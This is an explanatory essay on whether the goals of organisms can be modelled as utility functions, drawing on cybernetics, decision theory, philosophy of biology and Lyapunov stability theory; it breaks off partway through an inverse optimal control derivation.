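# Can the goals of living things be described as utility functions?

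## What is being claimed, and the ideas it uses

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent it describes chooses the option with the highest number, or the highest expected number when the outcomes are uncertain. Economists use utility functions to describe how people choose between goods and gambles. Organisms do something that looks related, as when a mammal keeps its temperature, water and energy within limits and returns to much the same condition after a disturbance. It also descends from ancestors that lived long enough to breed. Cyberneticists, biologists, economists and philosophers have proposed that this amounts to maximising a utility function, but they differ a good deal over what the numbers measure and how literally they mean the claim.

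Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and organisms, has a plain version of the claim. In the encyclopedia article *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, Heylighen and Joslyn (2001) describe three forms a goal can take. It can be a single state, such as the temperature set on a thermostat, which the heating works to restore. It can also be a set of acceptable states, such as all body temperatures between about 35 and 40 °C. Most generally, it can be a "fitness" function, defined on every state the system could be in, that gives how much one state is preferable to another. Control then means continually maximising that function.

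### From a point to a ranking

A single goal state, such as a temperature of 37 °C, separates that temperature from all others but doesn't rank the others. Ranking 36 °C above 30 °C requires an added assumption, such as "closer is better". A goal range that includes 36 and 39 °C but not 41 or 45 °C makes the first two equally good and the last two equally bad. A utility function gives each temperature a number, so any two can be ranked. If the sizes of the numbers count as well as their order, the function also specifies how much better one temperature is than another.

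A cutoff on the utility function gives a range, and its peak, if it has one, gives a single state. Going from a single state to a range, or from a range to a utility function, requires a further assumption. A range can be written as a function that is 1 for every temperature inside it and 0 for every temperature outside, but that function doesn't help an animal choose between 36 and 37 °C, or between two dangerous places, because it gives both options the same value.

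A utility function also need not include a target value. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* makes this point about organisms that maximise an internal reward signal, which gives them a direction, whereas a set point is a specific piece of information held in the system. Temperature has a best value somewhere in the middle, but a quantity to be maximised, such as the number of surviving offspring, has no value at which to stop.

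Heylighen has since put more weight on the range than on the function. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) follows the cyberneticist Ross Ashby in holding that achieving a goal means keeping many interconnected variables within limits, not optimising a one-dimensional function. But the paper also describes organisms as having evolved values aimed at maximising their fitness.

### States, limits and set points

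The state of a system is the list of the values of all its variables at one moment. Its state space is the set of all states it can be in, with one dimension for each variable. If a mammal's only variables were temperature and blood sugar, its state space would be a plane, and its life would be a path across that plane.

An attractor is a state or set of states that a system approaches from nearby starting points and returns to after small disturbances. The attractor's basin is the set of all starting points that lead to it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* gives the example of a pendulum, which comes to rest at its lowest point wherever it started. The pendulum of a spring-driven clock settles into a repeating swing, and that cycle is its attractor. A body temperature that rises every day and falls every night is more like the clock's pendulum than the resting one.

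Heylighen and Joslyn distinguish a goal from an ordinary stable equilibrium because a goal takes work to maintain. In a room at 20 °C, a living body stays near 37 °C by burning fuel and shivering, while a dead one cools from 37 °C to 20 °C and stays there. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022) still describes goals as attractors, but only includes attractors that are far from equilibrium. Whether this condition is enough to make an attractor a goal is still disputed.

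An essential variable is a quantity that must stay within limits if the organism is to survive. *The ASC Glossary*, from the American Society for Cybernetics, defines behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within physiological limits. Its example is carbon dioxide in the blood, which affects the blood's alkalinity. These limits are determined by what kills the organism, which may have no mechanism for detecting them.

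A set point requires a mechanism in the system that compares a variable's current value with a target value and acts to restore the target. A settling point is a stable value reached without such a mechanism. For example, a stone in the sun settles at the temperature where it gives off as much heat as it takes in. The two can look identical from the outside, and telling them apart usually requires interfering with the system.

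When an organism has set points, we can define its drive as a number that measures how far its internal state is from them. A mammal at 35 °C with a set point of 37 °C is two degrees off, and its drive falls as it warms up. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes a family of theories that derive what an animal finds rewarding from this kind of regulation, which keeps its essential variables within the bounds it needs to survive.

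### Two meanings of "fitness"

Heylighen and Joslyn are right to put "fitness" in quotation marks, because their function ranks the states of one system, while biologists use the word for a property of a type of organism. In biology, a type's fitness is its expected contribution to later generations, which in the simplest models is the expected number of offspring over a lifetime.

The difference matters most for the fitness gradient, which is how steeply, and in which direction, fitness changes with a trait across a population. In an invented example, suppose animals whose body temperature averages 37.0 °C raise 2.0 young and those averaging 37.5 °C raise 2.2. Fitness then rises by 0.4 young per degree. This gradient comes from comparing different animals, and none of them need be getting warmer or prefer to be warmer. If offspring inherit the trait, the population average may shift over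 generations. Biologists disagree about when such shifts amount to maximising fitness.

Reproductive value comes closer to what the cybernetic definition needs, because it is defined for states. It is the expected future reproductive success of an organism in a given state at a given time, if the organism acts optimally from then on. A vole with a body temperature of 34 °C on a winter evening has a lower reproductive value than the same vole at 37 °C if the lower temperature makes it less likely to live until spring.

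### What the numbers in a utility function are

Biologists can define fitness without asking what an animal prefers, but utility is defined in terms of choice. In *Neural basis of utility estimation* (Shizgal, 1997), if an animal consistently chooses one option in a given set of circumstances, that option has the higher utility at the time of the decision.

Suppose a lizard can rest on three ledges, at 30, 24 and 12 °C. Its preferences are complete if, for any two ledges, it either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if, whenever it likes ledge A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it also likes A at least as much as C. With finitely many options, these two conditions guarantee that a utility function exists. One such function gives each ledge the number of ledges it is at least as good as, counting itself. For a lizard that prefers warmer ledges, the numbers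 are 3, 2 and 1. The numbers 100, 7 and −5 would work equally well because only their order matters, and economists call such a function ordinal. If the lizard instead chose 30 over 24, 24 over 12 and 12 over 30, no numbers would work, because the number for the 30 °C ledge would have to be larger than itself.

The phrase "in a given set of circumstances" matters because an overheated lizard may well choose the 12 °C ledge. That choice is not inconsistent if the outcomes include the lizard's internal state as well as the ledge.

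Risk requires more. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, states the classical theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. The theorem has four axioms:

- completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries;
- transitivity: its preferences contain no cycles;
- continuity: small changes in probability do not cause abrupt reversals;
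- independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two it prefers.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function *u* on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers lottery *L* to lottery *M* exactly when

$$\sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\geq\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega).$$

Here *L*(ω) is the probability of outcome ω under *L*, so each side is an expected utility.

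To see how utilities are assigned, suppose a mouse prefers a warm nest to a cool nest, and a cool nest to a night in the open. We can set *u*(warm) = 1 and *u*(open) = 0. By continuity, the mouse finds some gamble between warmth and the open exactly as good as a certain cool nest. If that gamble has an 80 per cent chance of warmth, then *u*(cool) = 0.8. Now suppose the mouse must choose between two burrows. The left one offers a warm nest with probability 0.6 and otherwise a night in the open, so its expected utility is 0.6. The right one offers a cool nest with probability 0.7 and otherwise the open, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The mouse should choose the left burrow, even though its chance of a night in the open is 0.4 there and only 0.3 on the right.

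That prediction depends on the independence axiom. Because the animal values the cool nest exactly as much as an 80 per cent chance of a warm one, the axiom lets us replace the cool nest with that gamble. The right burrow then offers a 56 per cent chance of a warm nest, compared with 60 per cent for the left. An animal that treated guaranteed outcomes as special could satisfy the other three axioms and still go right.

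The function is unique only up to replacing *u* by *au* + *b*, where *a* is greater than zero. Multiplying the mouse's utilities by 10 and adding 5 gives the burrows scores of 11 and 10.6 and leaves the choice unchanged. Taking square roots instead keeps the three outcomes in order but raises the right burrow's score to about 0.63, which changes the choice to that burrow. So under risk, the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities describe which gambles the animal accepts. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, so a utility of 0.8 is not "80 per cent as good" as a utility of 1, and the axioms give no way to compare one mouse's 0.8 with another's. The numbers also do not measure pleasure or welfare, or imply that the mouse calculates anything.

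### Four readings of "can be described as"

Someone who holds that a utility function describes an organism's goals may mean any of four things:

1. Some utility function fits the behaviour (the fitting reading).
2. A simple utility function, worked out from some of the behaviour, predicts new behaviour (the predictive reading).
3. Natural selection should be expected to produce organisms that behave this way (the selection reading).
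4. The nervous system carries the quantity, and choice depends on it (the neural reading).

If any function is allowed, the fitting reading is almost trivially true. In the formal framework of *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), every variable in a model counts as an agent maximising a constant utility function. Such a description makes no substantive predictions, so it can't make false ones. Levine also notes that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. An animal that stays in a cold burrow may prefer the cold, or it may prefer warmth and wrongly estimate that it is colder outside. The fitting reading can be tested only if the observer fixes the options beforehand, because then a cycle like the lizard's can refute it.

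An experiment with monkeys is a good example of the predictive reading. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) describes how the neuroscientists William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz gave two monkeys choices between a guaranteed amount of juice and a fifty-fifty gamble over two amounts. They derived each monkey's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function from the guaranteed amounts it found as good as the gambles. They then confirmed that the function predicted choices involving gambles they had not used to build it, which it could have failed to do. The result covers only two monkeys and one kind of juice, and it is still an as-if description, meaning one that predicts behaviour by treating the animal as maximising something, without implying that anything inside the animal represents that quantity.

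The selection reading concerns what we should expect of living things before we observe them. In support of it, Levine argues that an agent with cyclic preferences will pay to trade its way round the cycle and end up poorer, so competition may favour agents without such cycles. Biologists have their own version in life-history theory, which studies how organisms divide resources between growth, survival and reproduction. *Health, consciousness, and the evolution of subjects* explains that fitness serves as the "common currency" of those trade-offs. Treating the organism as a single agent in this way requires what the philosopher Samir Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that the organism's evolved traits all serve one overall goal. According to *How many ways can you die?*, Okasha takes that goal to be enhancing the organism's fitness. Robson and Robalino find that selection favours maximising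 a suitable expected utility when the gambles individuals face are statistically independent. When individuals share the same risk, as in a drought, the favoured behaviour may violate expected utility theory.

The neural reading treats utility as a cause of choices rather than a summary of them. Stauffer and colleagues also recorded from dopamine neurons while the monkeys received unexpected juice, and firing rates rose with the amount of juice in roughly the shape of the utility curve derived from the monkeys' choices. Robson and Robalino take this as evidence that the brain represents utility directly and that the signal apparently drives choice. The first claim has better support, because a match between firing and utility shows that the quantity is present in the brain but not that choice depends on it. Robson and Robalino themselves report a continuing disagreement over whether dopamine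 mainly serves learning or reflects wanting. Fumagalli (2013), in *The Futile Search for True Utility*, contrasts this approach with traditional decision theory, where utility is a mathematical representation of preferences that the observer infers from choices.

Economists have terms for some of these readings. Robson and Samuelson (2026), in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, study how evolution may have shaped economic preferences, and Robson and Robalino describe Robson and Samuelson's classification of utility. Representational utility is only a device for describing behaviour, which is all that the fitting and predictive readings require. Substantive utility exists as measurable neural activity that drives choice, which is the neural reading. Hedonic utility is substantive utility that is also felt as pleasure, which none of the four readings requires. The classification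 has no term for the selection reading, because that reading concerns where the behaviour came from.

Robson and Samuelson treat any utility function that is substantive as also representational. Strictly, this holds only on average. Neural activity is noisy, and Robson and Robalino argue that the noise produces mistaken choices, especially between options of nearly equal value. Even if a mouse's brain carried a utility signal and the mouse chose by it, the mouse would still go right on some nights and left on others. No utility function would fit all of these choices unless it assigned the two burrows equal value.

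## When is a stable state a goal?

A chilled mammal warms back up to 37 °C, and a marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom. Both return to an attractor, but most people would say that only the mammal has a goal. If returning to a stable state were enough, almost everything would have goals, and we would learn very little about organisms by saying that they have them. Cyberneticists and philosophers have therefore looked for a further condition, but they still disagree about what it is.

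### Feedback, plasticity and persistence

The cybernetic answer goes back to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces their paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between a current state and an intended one. In negative feedback, the size of that gap controls what the system does next, and Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that all purposeful behaviour requires it. This removes the old puzzle of how a future goal can cause anything now. If a room is at 17 °C and the thermostat is set to 20 °C, the three-degree gap that turns the heating on already exists.

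Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, examines a 1977 paper in which the philosopher Ernest Nagel compared this approach with two others. On the intentional view, a process is goal-directed because an agent has the goal in mind, but this hardly fits a tadpole turning into a frog. On the program view, which the biologist Ernst Mayr held, a process is goal-directed because an evolved program, mainly genetic, encodes its endpoint. Nagel objected that the knee reflex is just as much the product of a program but isn't goal-directed, and that we can judge what an animal's goal is without seeing its program. Okasha finds the second objection weak, because how we recognise goal-directedness may differ from what makes a process goal-directed. He still rejects Mayr's view because he thinks genes respond too much to their surroundings to work as a fixed set of instructions.

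Nagel preferred the systems view, in which goal-directedness comes from how a system's parts are organised. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if the system adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. Nagel's example is the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. When someone drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it.

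The marble also passes this test, since it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side and comes back whenever you flick it away. So does a pendulum that swings to rest. To exclude them, Nagel added a requirement he called orthogonality, which says that the variables governing the system must be independent, so that within limits any value of one can occur with any value of the others. The marble fails this requirement because its position fixes the force that pulls it back. A steam engine with a governor meets it, since the spread of the governor's arms depends on the engine's speed only because someone has connected the two.

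### Work against disturbance

Heylighen's condition that a goal must be a far-from-equilibrium attractor can replace orthogonality. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* argues that such attractors also explain plasticity, persistence and negative feedback. When you push the marble uphill, your push supplies the energy for its return, but a mammal chilled by cold air has to burn fuel to warm up. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) compares a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows it, with a sailing boat, which can use the same wind to zigzag against it.

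This excludes the marble and the resting pendulum and includes the mammal, but it also seems to include a candle flame, which vaporises its own fuel and recovers from a gentle puff of air. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. They conclude that restoring an attractor is too permissive a test of agency, and define goal-directedness as maintenance that favours the system's own viability.

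Other researchers think the energy condition excludes too much. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) studied Lenia, a simulated grid whose cells take values between 0 and 1 and all follow one local rule. Some patterns keep their shape as they travel across the grid. The researchers stopped information from certain regions from reaching the patterns, and three of the four patterns tested tended to turn away from these regions or skirt them, although nobody had designed them to. After a disturbance, a pattern could regain its shape while heading in a new direction. Lenia has no obvious energy variable, so these patterns have no goals under Heylighen's condition. Cool and colleagues would rather place marbles, Lenia patterns and people on one scale, according to how complex their attractors and basins are. Such a scale would not sharply separate marbles from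 mammals, and they leave open whether anyone can construct the measure it needs.

### Bedau's pendulums

The philosopher Mark Bedau doubts that any condition of this sort will work. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls the difficulty the equilibrium problem. His argument starts from the premises that marbles and pendulums are plastic and persistent, and that they have no goals. A further condition must therefore exclude them without also excluding real cases such as the regulation of water in the blood. Bedau tries six that mention only a system's variables and causes, and finds a counterexample to each:

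- **At least two independent variables govern the system.** A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because the local temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity.
- **There are at least two independent restoring forces.** A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it passes.
- **The restoring forces are also coordinated.** The blood-water system fails, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other.
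- **Disturbing forces are independent of restoring forces.** Most real goal-directed systems fail, because they balance one against the other.
- **The two are independent except for the balance that the system itself creates.** The marble passes, because shattering the bowl destroys its balance too.
- **The causal link between disturbance and correction is not simple and direct.** A pendulum passes if the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature of its rubber band.

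Heylighen's energy condition is not on this list, but a small change to the magnetic pendulum poses a problem for it. If a powered electromagnet placed to one side holds the steel bob away from the vertical, the bob needs a continuing supply of energy to stay there and returns after a nudge, but it has no more of a goal than before.

Bedau argues that a marble can become part of a goal-directed system without any change in how it moves. His example is an animal whose organ of balance is a marble-like body in a bowl-like cavity. The marble rolls as it always did, but its behaviour now helps the animal stay upright, and the organ has a function. He infers that ordinary equilibria are not goal-directed because they lack value, meaning that their behaviour need not be good for anything. "Good for" means serving the interests of something that has interests of its own, whatever anyone else thinks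 of it. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the vortex in a draining bath, even though the vortex needs water to continue.

This result is weaker than it may first appear. Six failures do not show that a seventh condition would fail, and Bedau offers value as a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. He also leaves the question of why plants have interests and vortices don't to a theory of value. A biologist who already knew which things had interests would have most of the answer to when a stable state is a goal. And even if Bedau is right, the fact that warmth is good for an animal does not give us a utility function, because it does not determine how much warmth is worth compared with food.

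### The missing stream

Okasha has a different objection to the systems view. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched even though the stream has dried up. Its goal can't be a state that it reaches and then maintains, because there is no such state, and feedback from the stream can't explain the journey. More generally, the same behaviour is compatible with several endpoints, so we can't tell which one is the goal by watching. Knowing what the salmon would do in other circumstances might narrow the choice, but Okasha thinks it is better to look inside the animal.

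His preferred candidate is an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps to produce the behaviour. The system compares this state with its actual condition and acts to change that condition. A set point is a simple case. The representation need not be conscious, and it can represent something that no longer exists, such as a stream that has disappeared.

The table below gives the results for the five hard cases. Benefit is necessary but not sufficient for a goal, so a "yes" in that column does not establish one.

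| Case | Plastic and persistent? | Far-from-equilibrium attractor? | Benefits something? | Represents the endpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pendulum coming to rest | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thermostat heating a room | Yes | Yes | Yes, the occupants | Yes, if its setting counts |
| Woodpecker hunting grubs | Yes | Yes, if being fed is the attractor | Yes, the woodpecker | Probably |
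| Salmon whose stream has dried up | There is no endpoint to reach | No | Not on this journey | Yes, if it represents the stream |

Only the last column gives the salmon the goal we would naturally attribute to it, but the condition after "if" may not be met. Flexible behaviour can come from very simple mechanisms. Okasha describes the hunting spider *Portia*, which seems to plan its long detours around obstacles. Experiments showed that it uses the horizontal lines in its field of vision to decide which way to move. It is also unclear whether a genome represents an adult frog in any useful sense. If development and physiology turn out not to involve inner representations, Okasha would conclude that the processes people call goal-directed have no common nature, and that we group them together because they all look to us like someone trying to do something.

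A goal can also differ from the benefit that explains why a behaviour evolved. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experimenters can show, by changing artificial light, that the plankton move to keep the light around them roughly constant. Wright called constant light the goal and a constant oxygen supply the function, meaning the effect for which selection favoured the behaviour. Okasha points out that the benefit is more likely something else that varies with light, such as safety from predators.

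A utility function for the plankton could score depths by light or by safety. The two scores would rank depths similarly in a lake, where dark water is usually safer. Under a lamp the rankings would differ, and the plankton would move according to the light.

### Room for error

Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, try to treat goals as attractors while allowing for failure. They agree that a goal can't simply be an attractor. If a goal is whatever state a system ends up in, no animal can ever fail, and the ultimate goal of every living thing is to die. Goals also disappear once an animal has achieved them. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) expresses the idea that a goal is an attractor by requiring an individual that enters its goal state to stay there forever, but an animal that has drunk goes off to feed.

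Their alternative is a temporary attractor that organises a stretch of behaviour from beginning to end. The goal must shape how the behaviour starts. While the behaviour continues, the animal must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method. When it ends, success and failure must have different consequences. The animal moves on to something else if it succeeds, but otherwise adjusts its method, tries a new one, or gives up in a way that fits its other goals. A washing machine stuck on one program does not qualify, because it repeats itself whatever the result.

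Their main example is an error that infants make at 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A. Barandiaran and Rama say that the infant's goal is still the toy, and that a well-practised reach no longer matches it. If the goal were just the state where the movement ends, reaching A would be a success.

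Barandiaran and Rama treat the salmon's problem similarly, using the example of a bird that migrates to a breeding ground where it can no longer breed. The place still organises the bird's flight, so it can still be the goal. To check this, we would have to see what the bird does on arrival. If it searches nearby, that is evidence of a goal it has failed to reach. If it circles the old site indefinitely, the case is weaker. This test comes close to the appeal to hypothetical behaviour that Okasha mentions and sets aside. Barandiaran and Rama also allow that one could describe the same dispositions as representations, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

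Their answer to Bedau is that the standard of success comes from the organism's own organisation. The liver and lungs depend on the heart pumping, and the heart depends on them, so a heart that stops has failed by a standard that no observer supplied. Habits and goals depend on one another in a similar way, and the overall goal is to maintain the whole. But *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* points out that this organisational approach is ambiguous about whether the goal is the organism's existence in general or the particular conditions that keep it in existence. An organism that reorganises itself to survive is pursuing its goal in the first sense, but may have changed its goal in the second.

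Pacific salmon are a harder case for explaining goals through self-maintenance, because they swim persistently upstream to spawn and then die. Busseniers and colleagues, who are otherwise sympathetic to this explanation, accept that systems sometimes have goals that go against their survival.

### Regulation as an observer's description

It is also possible to let the observer choose the goal and then ask what follows. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, do this with a deterministic agent and environment that change in discrete steps. The observer picks a "good set" *G* of combined states, each consisting of an agent state *x* and an environment state *y*. The agent counts as a good regulator if there is a set *R* of combined states that:

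- contains at least one state;
- lies entirely inside *G*;
- is closed, so that a system in *R* at one step is still in *R* at the next.

A system that starts in *R* therefore stays in *G* forever.

Suppose a heater warms a room by one degree per step when on, and the room cools by one degree per step when the heater is off. The heater switches off when it senses 22 °C or more and on when it senses 20 °C or less. If it starts on at 20 °C, it cycles through four states: on at 20, on at 21, off at 22, and off at 21. If the good set is every temperature from 19 to 25 °C, these four states form a suitable *R*. If the good set is 21 °C alone, there is no such *R*, because the temperature never stays at 21 °C. So the observer chooses the goal, but whether the heater achieves it is a matter of fact.

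The theorem concerns beliefs. For each state of the agent, define

$$\psi(x)=\{y : (x,y)\in R\}, \qquad \phi(x)=\{y : (x,y)\in G\}.$$

The observer reads ψ(*x*) as the environment states that the agent considers possible, and φ(*x*) as those that would satisfy its goal. In the example, the observer interprets a heater that is on as believing the room is at 20 or 21 °C, and one that is off as believing it is at 21 or 22 °C. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator, with sets *G* and *R*, exactly when these beliefs update consistently as it acts and senses, are nonempty in at least one of its states, and always imply that its goal is satisfied.

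The theorem does not solve the equilibrium problem, and the paper does not claim that it does. The paper describes the goal and the beliefs as part of an observer's stance, and says that another observer could attribute different ones. The theorem even covers a doorstop, which has only one state and so one unchanging "belief". A marble resting in a bowl would also pass if the observer chose the bottom as the good set. For organisms, the paper suggests that the good set might stand in for a hypothesis about evolutionary history, and that hypothesis would need its own evidence.

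### Does body weight have a target?

An adult's weight can stay fairly steady for years, and many people who lose weight on a diet regain it. In the set-point model, the brain compares a signal from body fat with a target, then adjusts appetite and energy use to bring body fat back to that target. The settling-point model has no target. A heavier body burns more energy, so weight stops rising when expenditure catches up with intake.

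Both models predict that weight returns after a diet. A person who burns 25 kcal a day per kilogram and eats 1,750 kcal a day settles at 70 kg. If a diet brings them down to 60 kg, they burn only 1,500 kcal a day, so going back to their usual meals leaves a daily surplus of 250 kcal. The surplus shrinks to nothing as they approach 70 kg again. If their meals grow to 2,000 kcal a day, they settle at 80 kg and nothing resists the change. To tell the models apart, we need to know whether losing or gaining fat changes appetite and energy use by more than the change in body size explains.

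There is good evidence that bodies regulate their weight toward a target, especially after weight loss. Mice that cannot make leptin, a hormone released by fat tissue, overeat and become very fat, and leptin injections reduce both their appetite and their weight. In the Minnesota starvation experiment of 1944–45, 36 men lost about a quarter of their weight over 24 weeks. Those who could later eat freely ate far more than before and temporarily had more fat than at the start. Rudolph Leibel, Michael Rosenbaum and Jules Hirsch reported in 1995 that people who stayed 10 per cent below their usual weight burned less energy per kilogram of lean tissue, and people who stayed 10 per cent above it burned more. Siberian hamsters lose weight as winter approaches, even with plenty of food. If researchers underfeed them for a while and then let them eat freely, they return to the weight that is normal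 for that point in the season rather than to their earlier weight, which is hard to explain unless their target changes.

A fixed set point is hard to reconcile with the rise in obesity over recent decades, which has been too fast for genetic change to explain. A 2011 review by John Speakman, David Levitsky and colleagues, *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, found that the set-point model accounts poorly for social and environmental influences on weight, and the settling-point model for the genetics and physiology. The review also discusses the dual-intervention model, in which the body resists weight loss below a lower limit and weight gain above an upper one. Between the limits, weight varies with food and habits. Speakman has suggested that the risk of starvation sets the lower limit and the risk of predation the upper one. Great tits were heavier in years when sparrowhawks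 were absent, which fits the suggestion about predation.

The dual-intervention model probably fits this mixture of findings best. It explains, for example, why a fall in leptin increases appetite strongly while extra leptin does little for most people with obesity. But it is harder to refute, because the limits can differ from person to person and researchers usually have to infer them from the weights they are trying to explain. If the model is right, someone who has weighed 72 kg for ten years may have no target weight, only limits at perhaps 60 and 85 kg that their weight has never reached.

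## From a stable state to a function that is maximised

A stable state, whether or not it is a goal, has a function associated with it that resembles a utility function. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way to prove that a system is stable without solving its equations. The method needs a function *V* of the system's state that is zero at the resting state, positive at every other state nearby, and never rises as the system moves. *Metriplectic relaxation to equilibria* (2025) sets out the modern form of Lyapunov's theorem, which says that a resting state with such a function is stable, meaning that a system starting close enough to it stays close. If *V* falls at every nearby state except the resting one, the system also approaches the resting state, which is then called an attractor.

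To get a utility function we need the reverse, that every attractor has such a *V*. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (2015) surveys the theorems on this question, which show that every attractor does. *V* is a function of the state that falls along every path into the attractor, so −*V* rises along those paths and peaks at the attractor. −*V* could be called the system's utility.

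### Too many functions

Suppose a body's temperature *x* obeys

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k(x - x^*),$$

where *k* is positive and *x\** is 37 °C. The body warms when it is below 37 °C and cools when it is above, and it changes faster the further away it is. Let *V* = (*x* − *x\**)². Then

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = 2(x - x^*)\frac{dx}{dt} = -2k(x - x^*)^2,$$

which is negative everywhere except at 37 °C, so *V* does what Lyapunov's method requires. But the plain distance |*x* − *x\**| also falls along every path, and so does (*x* − *x\**)⁴. So does a lopsided function that equals the square below 37 °C and ten times the square above it.

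These functions rank the states in different orders. The square gives 38 °C a penalty of 1 and 35 °C a penalty of 4, so 38 °C is better. The lopsided function gives them penalties of 10 and 4, so 35 °C is better. Watching the body doesn't show which ranking is right, because it approaches 37 °C from one side or the other and never moves from 35 to 38 °C or back. Its path shows only that, on each side, temperatures closer to 37 °C are better.

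Functions that rank states in the same order can rank risky options differently. For example, one option might be to be two degrees too cold for certain, and the other a coin toss between exactly 37 °C and three degrees too cold. If the penalty is the distance from 37 °C, the averages are 2 and 1.5, so the coin toss is better. If it is the squared distance, they are 4 and 4.5, so the certain option is better. The equation for *x* is the same in both cases. The equation also doesn't show what the animal would give up to be warmer. One mammal might follow this curve by burning fat and another by sitting next to a stove, and *V* would be identical for both. The system also has only one way to move from each state, so we never see it turn down an alternative.

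*V* doesn't determine how the system moves, either. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a system that obeys *dx*/*dt* = −*x*, for which *x*⁴ is a Lyapunov function. Steepest descent on *x*⁴ would ordinarily mean *dx*/*dt* = −4*x*³. At *x* = 0.1, the system moves at a speed of 0.1, but steepest descent gives 0.004. We can make the two agree by changing how we measure distance at each point, but the new measure isn't valid at *x* = 0 because it gives every small step there a length of zero.

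In some theories, the brain minimises a function by steepest descent, but the direction of steepest descent depends on how distance is measured. Surace and colleagues describe two papers, from 2007 and 2013, that use the same function for a neuron but predict different changes in the neuron because they measure distance differently. Many patterns of change count as steepest descent under some measure of distance, so such theories predict little unless something independent, such as energy use, determines which measure to use.

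When a system has more than one variable, the obvious function may not be a Lyapunov function. A marble's height in a bowl isn't one, because it rises again after the marble rolls through the bottom. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* uses total energy as the Lyapunov function for a particle slowed by friction. The energy falls at a rate proportional to the square of the speed, so it stops falling for an instant each time the marble turns round. The marble's "utility" is therefore its total energy with the sign changed.

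### Rhythms

Many attractors in living things are cycles. No utility that depends only on the state can rise all the way round a cycle, for the same reason that no numbers could represent the lizard's circular preferences. If the utility never falls along the cycle, it must be constant there.

We can still measure the distance to the cycle as a whole. For example, a point might turn at a steady rate around the centre of a plane while its distance *r* from the centre obeys *dr*/*dt* = *r*(1 − *r*²). It ends up circling at *r* = 1. The function *V* = (*r* − 1)² changes at the rate −2*r*(*r* − 1)²(*r* + 1), so it falls everywhere except on the circle and at the centre. *V* is zero everywhere on the circle, so the system is "indifferent" between the states it keeps moving through.

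For a daily temperature rhythm, the state has to include the time of day. Suppose an animal's normal temperature is 36.5 °C before dawn and 37.3 °C in the late afternoon. We can score its temperature by the distance from what is normal for the hour, so 37.3 °C scores badly at 4 a.m. The function still gives the normal afternoon temperature the same value as the normal dawn one. An animal that feeds, drinks and sleeps in turn may work hard to get from each state to the next, but a function of this kind gives all of them the same value.

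One solution is to score whole paths instead of single states. A thirsty animal that leaves its food to find water may be better off over the day, even if it is worse off for an hour. Control engineers score a path by adding up a penalty over time, which can also include the effort that *V* leaves out.

### Is a feedback rule the best for anything?

Engineers usually choose a cost and then look for the control rule that minimises it. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman reversed the problem by starting with the rule. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) recounts his finding that not every feedback rule that stabilises a linear system is optimal for some meaningful cost. Finding the costs that a given rule minimises is called inverse optimal control.

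A case with one variable is enough to see why. Let *x* be a deviation from a target and *u* a corrective action, with

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax + u, \qquad u = -kx.$$

The deviation then changes at the rate (*a* − *k*)*x*, so the rule is stable whenever *k* is greater than *a*. Suppose the cost is

$$\int_0^\infty (qx^2 + ru^2)\,dt,$$

where *q* is the price of deviation and *r*, which is positive, is the price of effort. If *px*² is the lowest total cost that is still to come from state *x*, then the best action satisfies

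$$\min_u \left[\,qx^2 + ru^2 + 2px(ax+u)\,\right] = 0.$$

The first two terms are the cost being paid now, and the third is the rate at which the remaining cost changes. Setting the derivative with respect to *u* to zero gives *u* = −(*p*/*r*)*x*, so *k* = *p*/*r*. Putting this back into the equation gives

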